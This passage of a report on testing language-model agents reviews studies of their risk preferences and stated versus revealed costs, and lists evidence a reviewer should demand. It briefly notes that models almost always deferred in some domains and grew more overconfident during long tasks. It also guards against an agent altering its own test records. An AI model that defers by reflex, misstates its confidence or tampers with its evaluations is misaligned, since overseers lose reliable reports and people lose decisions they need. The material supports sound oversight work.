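Several studies have tested choices about risk directly. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six models pairs of lotteries over money and fitted many kinds of utility function to the answers. They then used each model's best function to predict its new choices, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right 94% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the base versions of these two models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the figures were 70% and 75% respectively. They were 74% for Qwen2.5-MATH-7B and 60% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model.

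A standard questionnaire about financial risk did not show these differences, because it rated all six models as having average risk tolerance. The scores also changed easily with the tone of the prompt. A cautious tone put Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the lowest category, and an aggressive tone put it in the highest.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models choose as people do. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes people as weighing losses more heavily than equal gains and distorting probabilities. The study's human benchmark weighs losses 2.6 times as heavily as gains. Among the seven models, this factor ranged from 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 4.0 for GPT-5-Mini, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1.5. The theory fit the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct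 too poorly for their figures to mean much.

The researchers then replaced numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", chosen to match the probability that each model seemed to assign to them. The fitted attitudes to risk still changed. A plant's operators often describe danger in words, so testing an agent only with percentages leaves out many of the messages it will receive.

Poor fit to prospect theory is some evidence against expected utility too, because prospect theory includes expected utility with a simple power curve as a special case. But the fitted version of the theory also assumes a fixed amount of randomness in each choice, so a tested model with stable preferences would still fit badly if it chose more consistently or more erratically than assumed.

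These results conflict with *Utility Engineering* less than they seem to. Most of the models in the two risk studies were small, and Mazeika and colleagues also found the least coherence in small models. The larger models in the prospect theory study tended to fit better as well. The disagreement is about how far a consistent ranking of outcomes carries over to decisions, and testers can study that only if they know what the model believes.

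### Separating what a model believes from what it prefers

Nobody could tell from the reactor operators' logs whether the operators feared an explosion or expected one, and a language model's choices are ambiguous in the same way. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked language models two separate questions about each patient. One asked for the probability of a disease. The other asked the model to decide that the patient had the disease, decide that the patient didn't, or defer. From the answers, the researchers estimated the penalties each model implicitly assigned to a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral.

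The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The table shows how often each model's decision was best given the probability the model stated, under three sets of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
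| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted penalties predicted the models' behavior much better than the penalties the models reported, which were a poor guide to it. Some of that success is easy to achieve, though, because several models almost always deferred in some domains. A very low penalty for deferring explains this behavior but doesn't show how the model would trade a missed disease against a false alarm.

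Putting a probability in the prompt made decisions more consistent, but it also changed the fitted costs. The models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. Adding a risk estimate to the reactor agent's prompt could therefore make it less likely to call an engineer, even if the estimate is correct, so the designer has to repeat the test after such a change.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Writing "an explosion is 99 times as bad as a lost batch" in a prompt therefore doesn't ensure that the agent will act on that ratio.

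Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tests how much choices reveal without separate questions about beliefs. In the fitted model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

e^(α · EU),

where EU is the option's expected utility and α measures how closely the choices follow it. In simulations, realistic amounts of data were enough to estimate α well but left the beliefs and utilities uncertain. Adding lotteries with known probabilities should solve this in principle. In practice, for the same number of choices, it narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%.

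Helzner then tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on bets about urns, while varying the setting that controls how random a model's output is. This setting had a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The method can therefore compare one agent under different conditions, but a good α doesn't show that the agent's preferences match its owner's.

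A model's confidence can also change during a task. Barkan and colleagues, who found that models decide sensibly given their overconfident estimates, also asked ten models for their chance of success after every step of long programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models tested became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. A tester who asks for a probability only at the start would miss these changes.

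Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies. Coherence and quality of fit both changed with scale, so the published figures are a poor guide to a current model. A designer should therefore rerun the tests on the exact version that will control the plant.

### Evidence a reviewer should ask to see

- The complete function, with its discount, step length and ending conditions, and the source of each weight.
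- The indifference points in everyday units, such as batches per explosion, and the name of the person who accepted them.
- Every pair of histories that the function and the people at risk rank differently.
- The agent's score under its own function, next to the score of the best known policy.
- Results from simulations in which the cues present in training no longer match the real danger.
- For a language model, probabilities and decisions from separate conversations, in several wordings, and the share of new decisions that the fitted costs predict.
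- Records of the test runs from an instrument that the agent could not alter.
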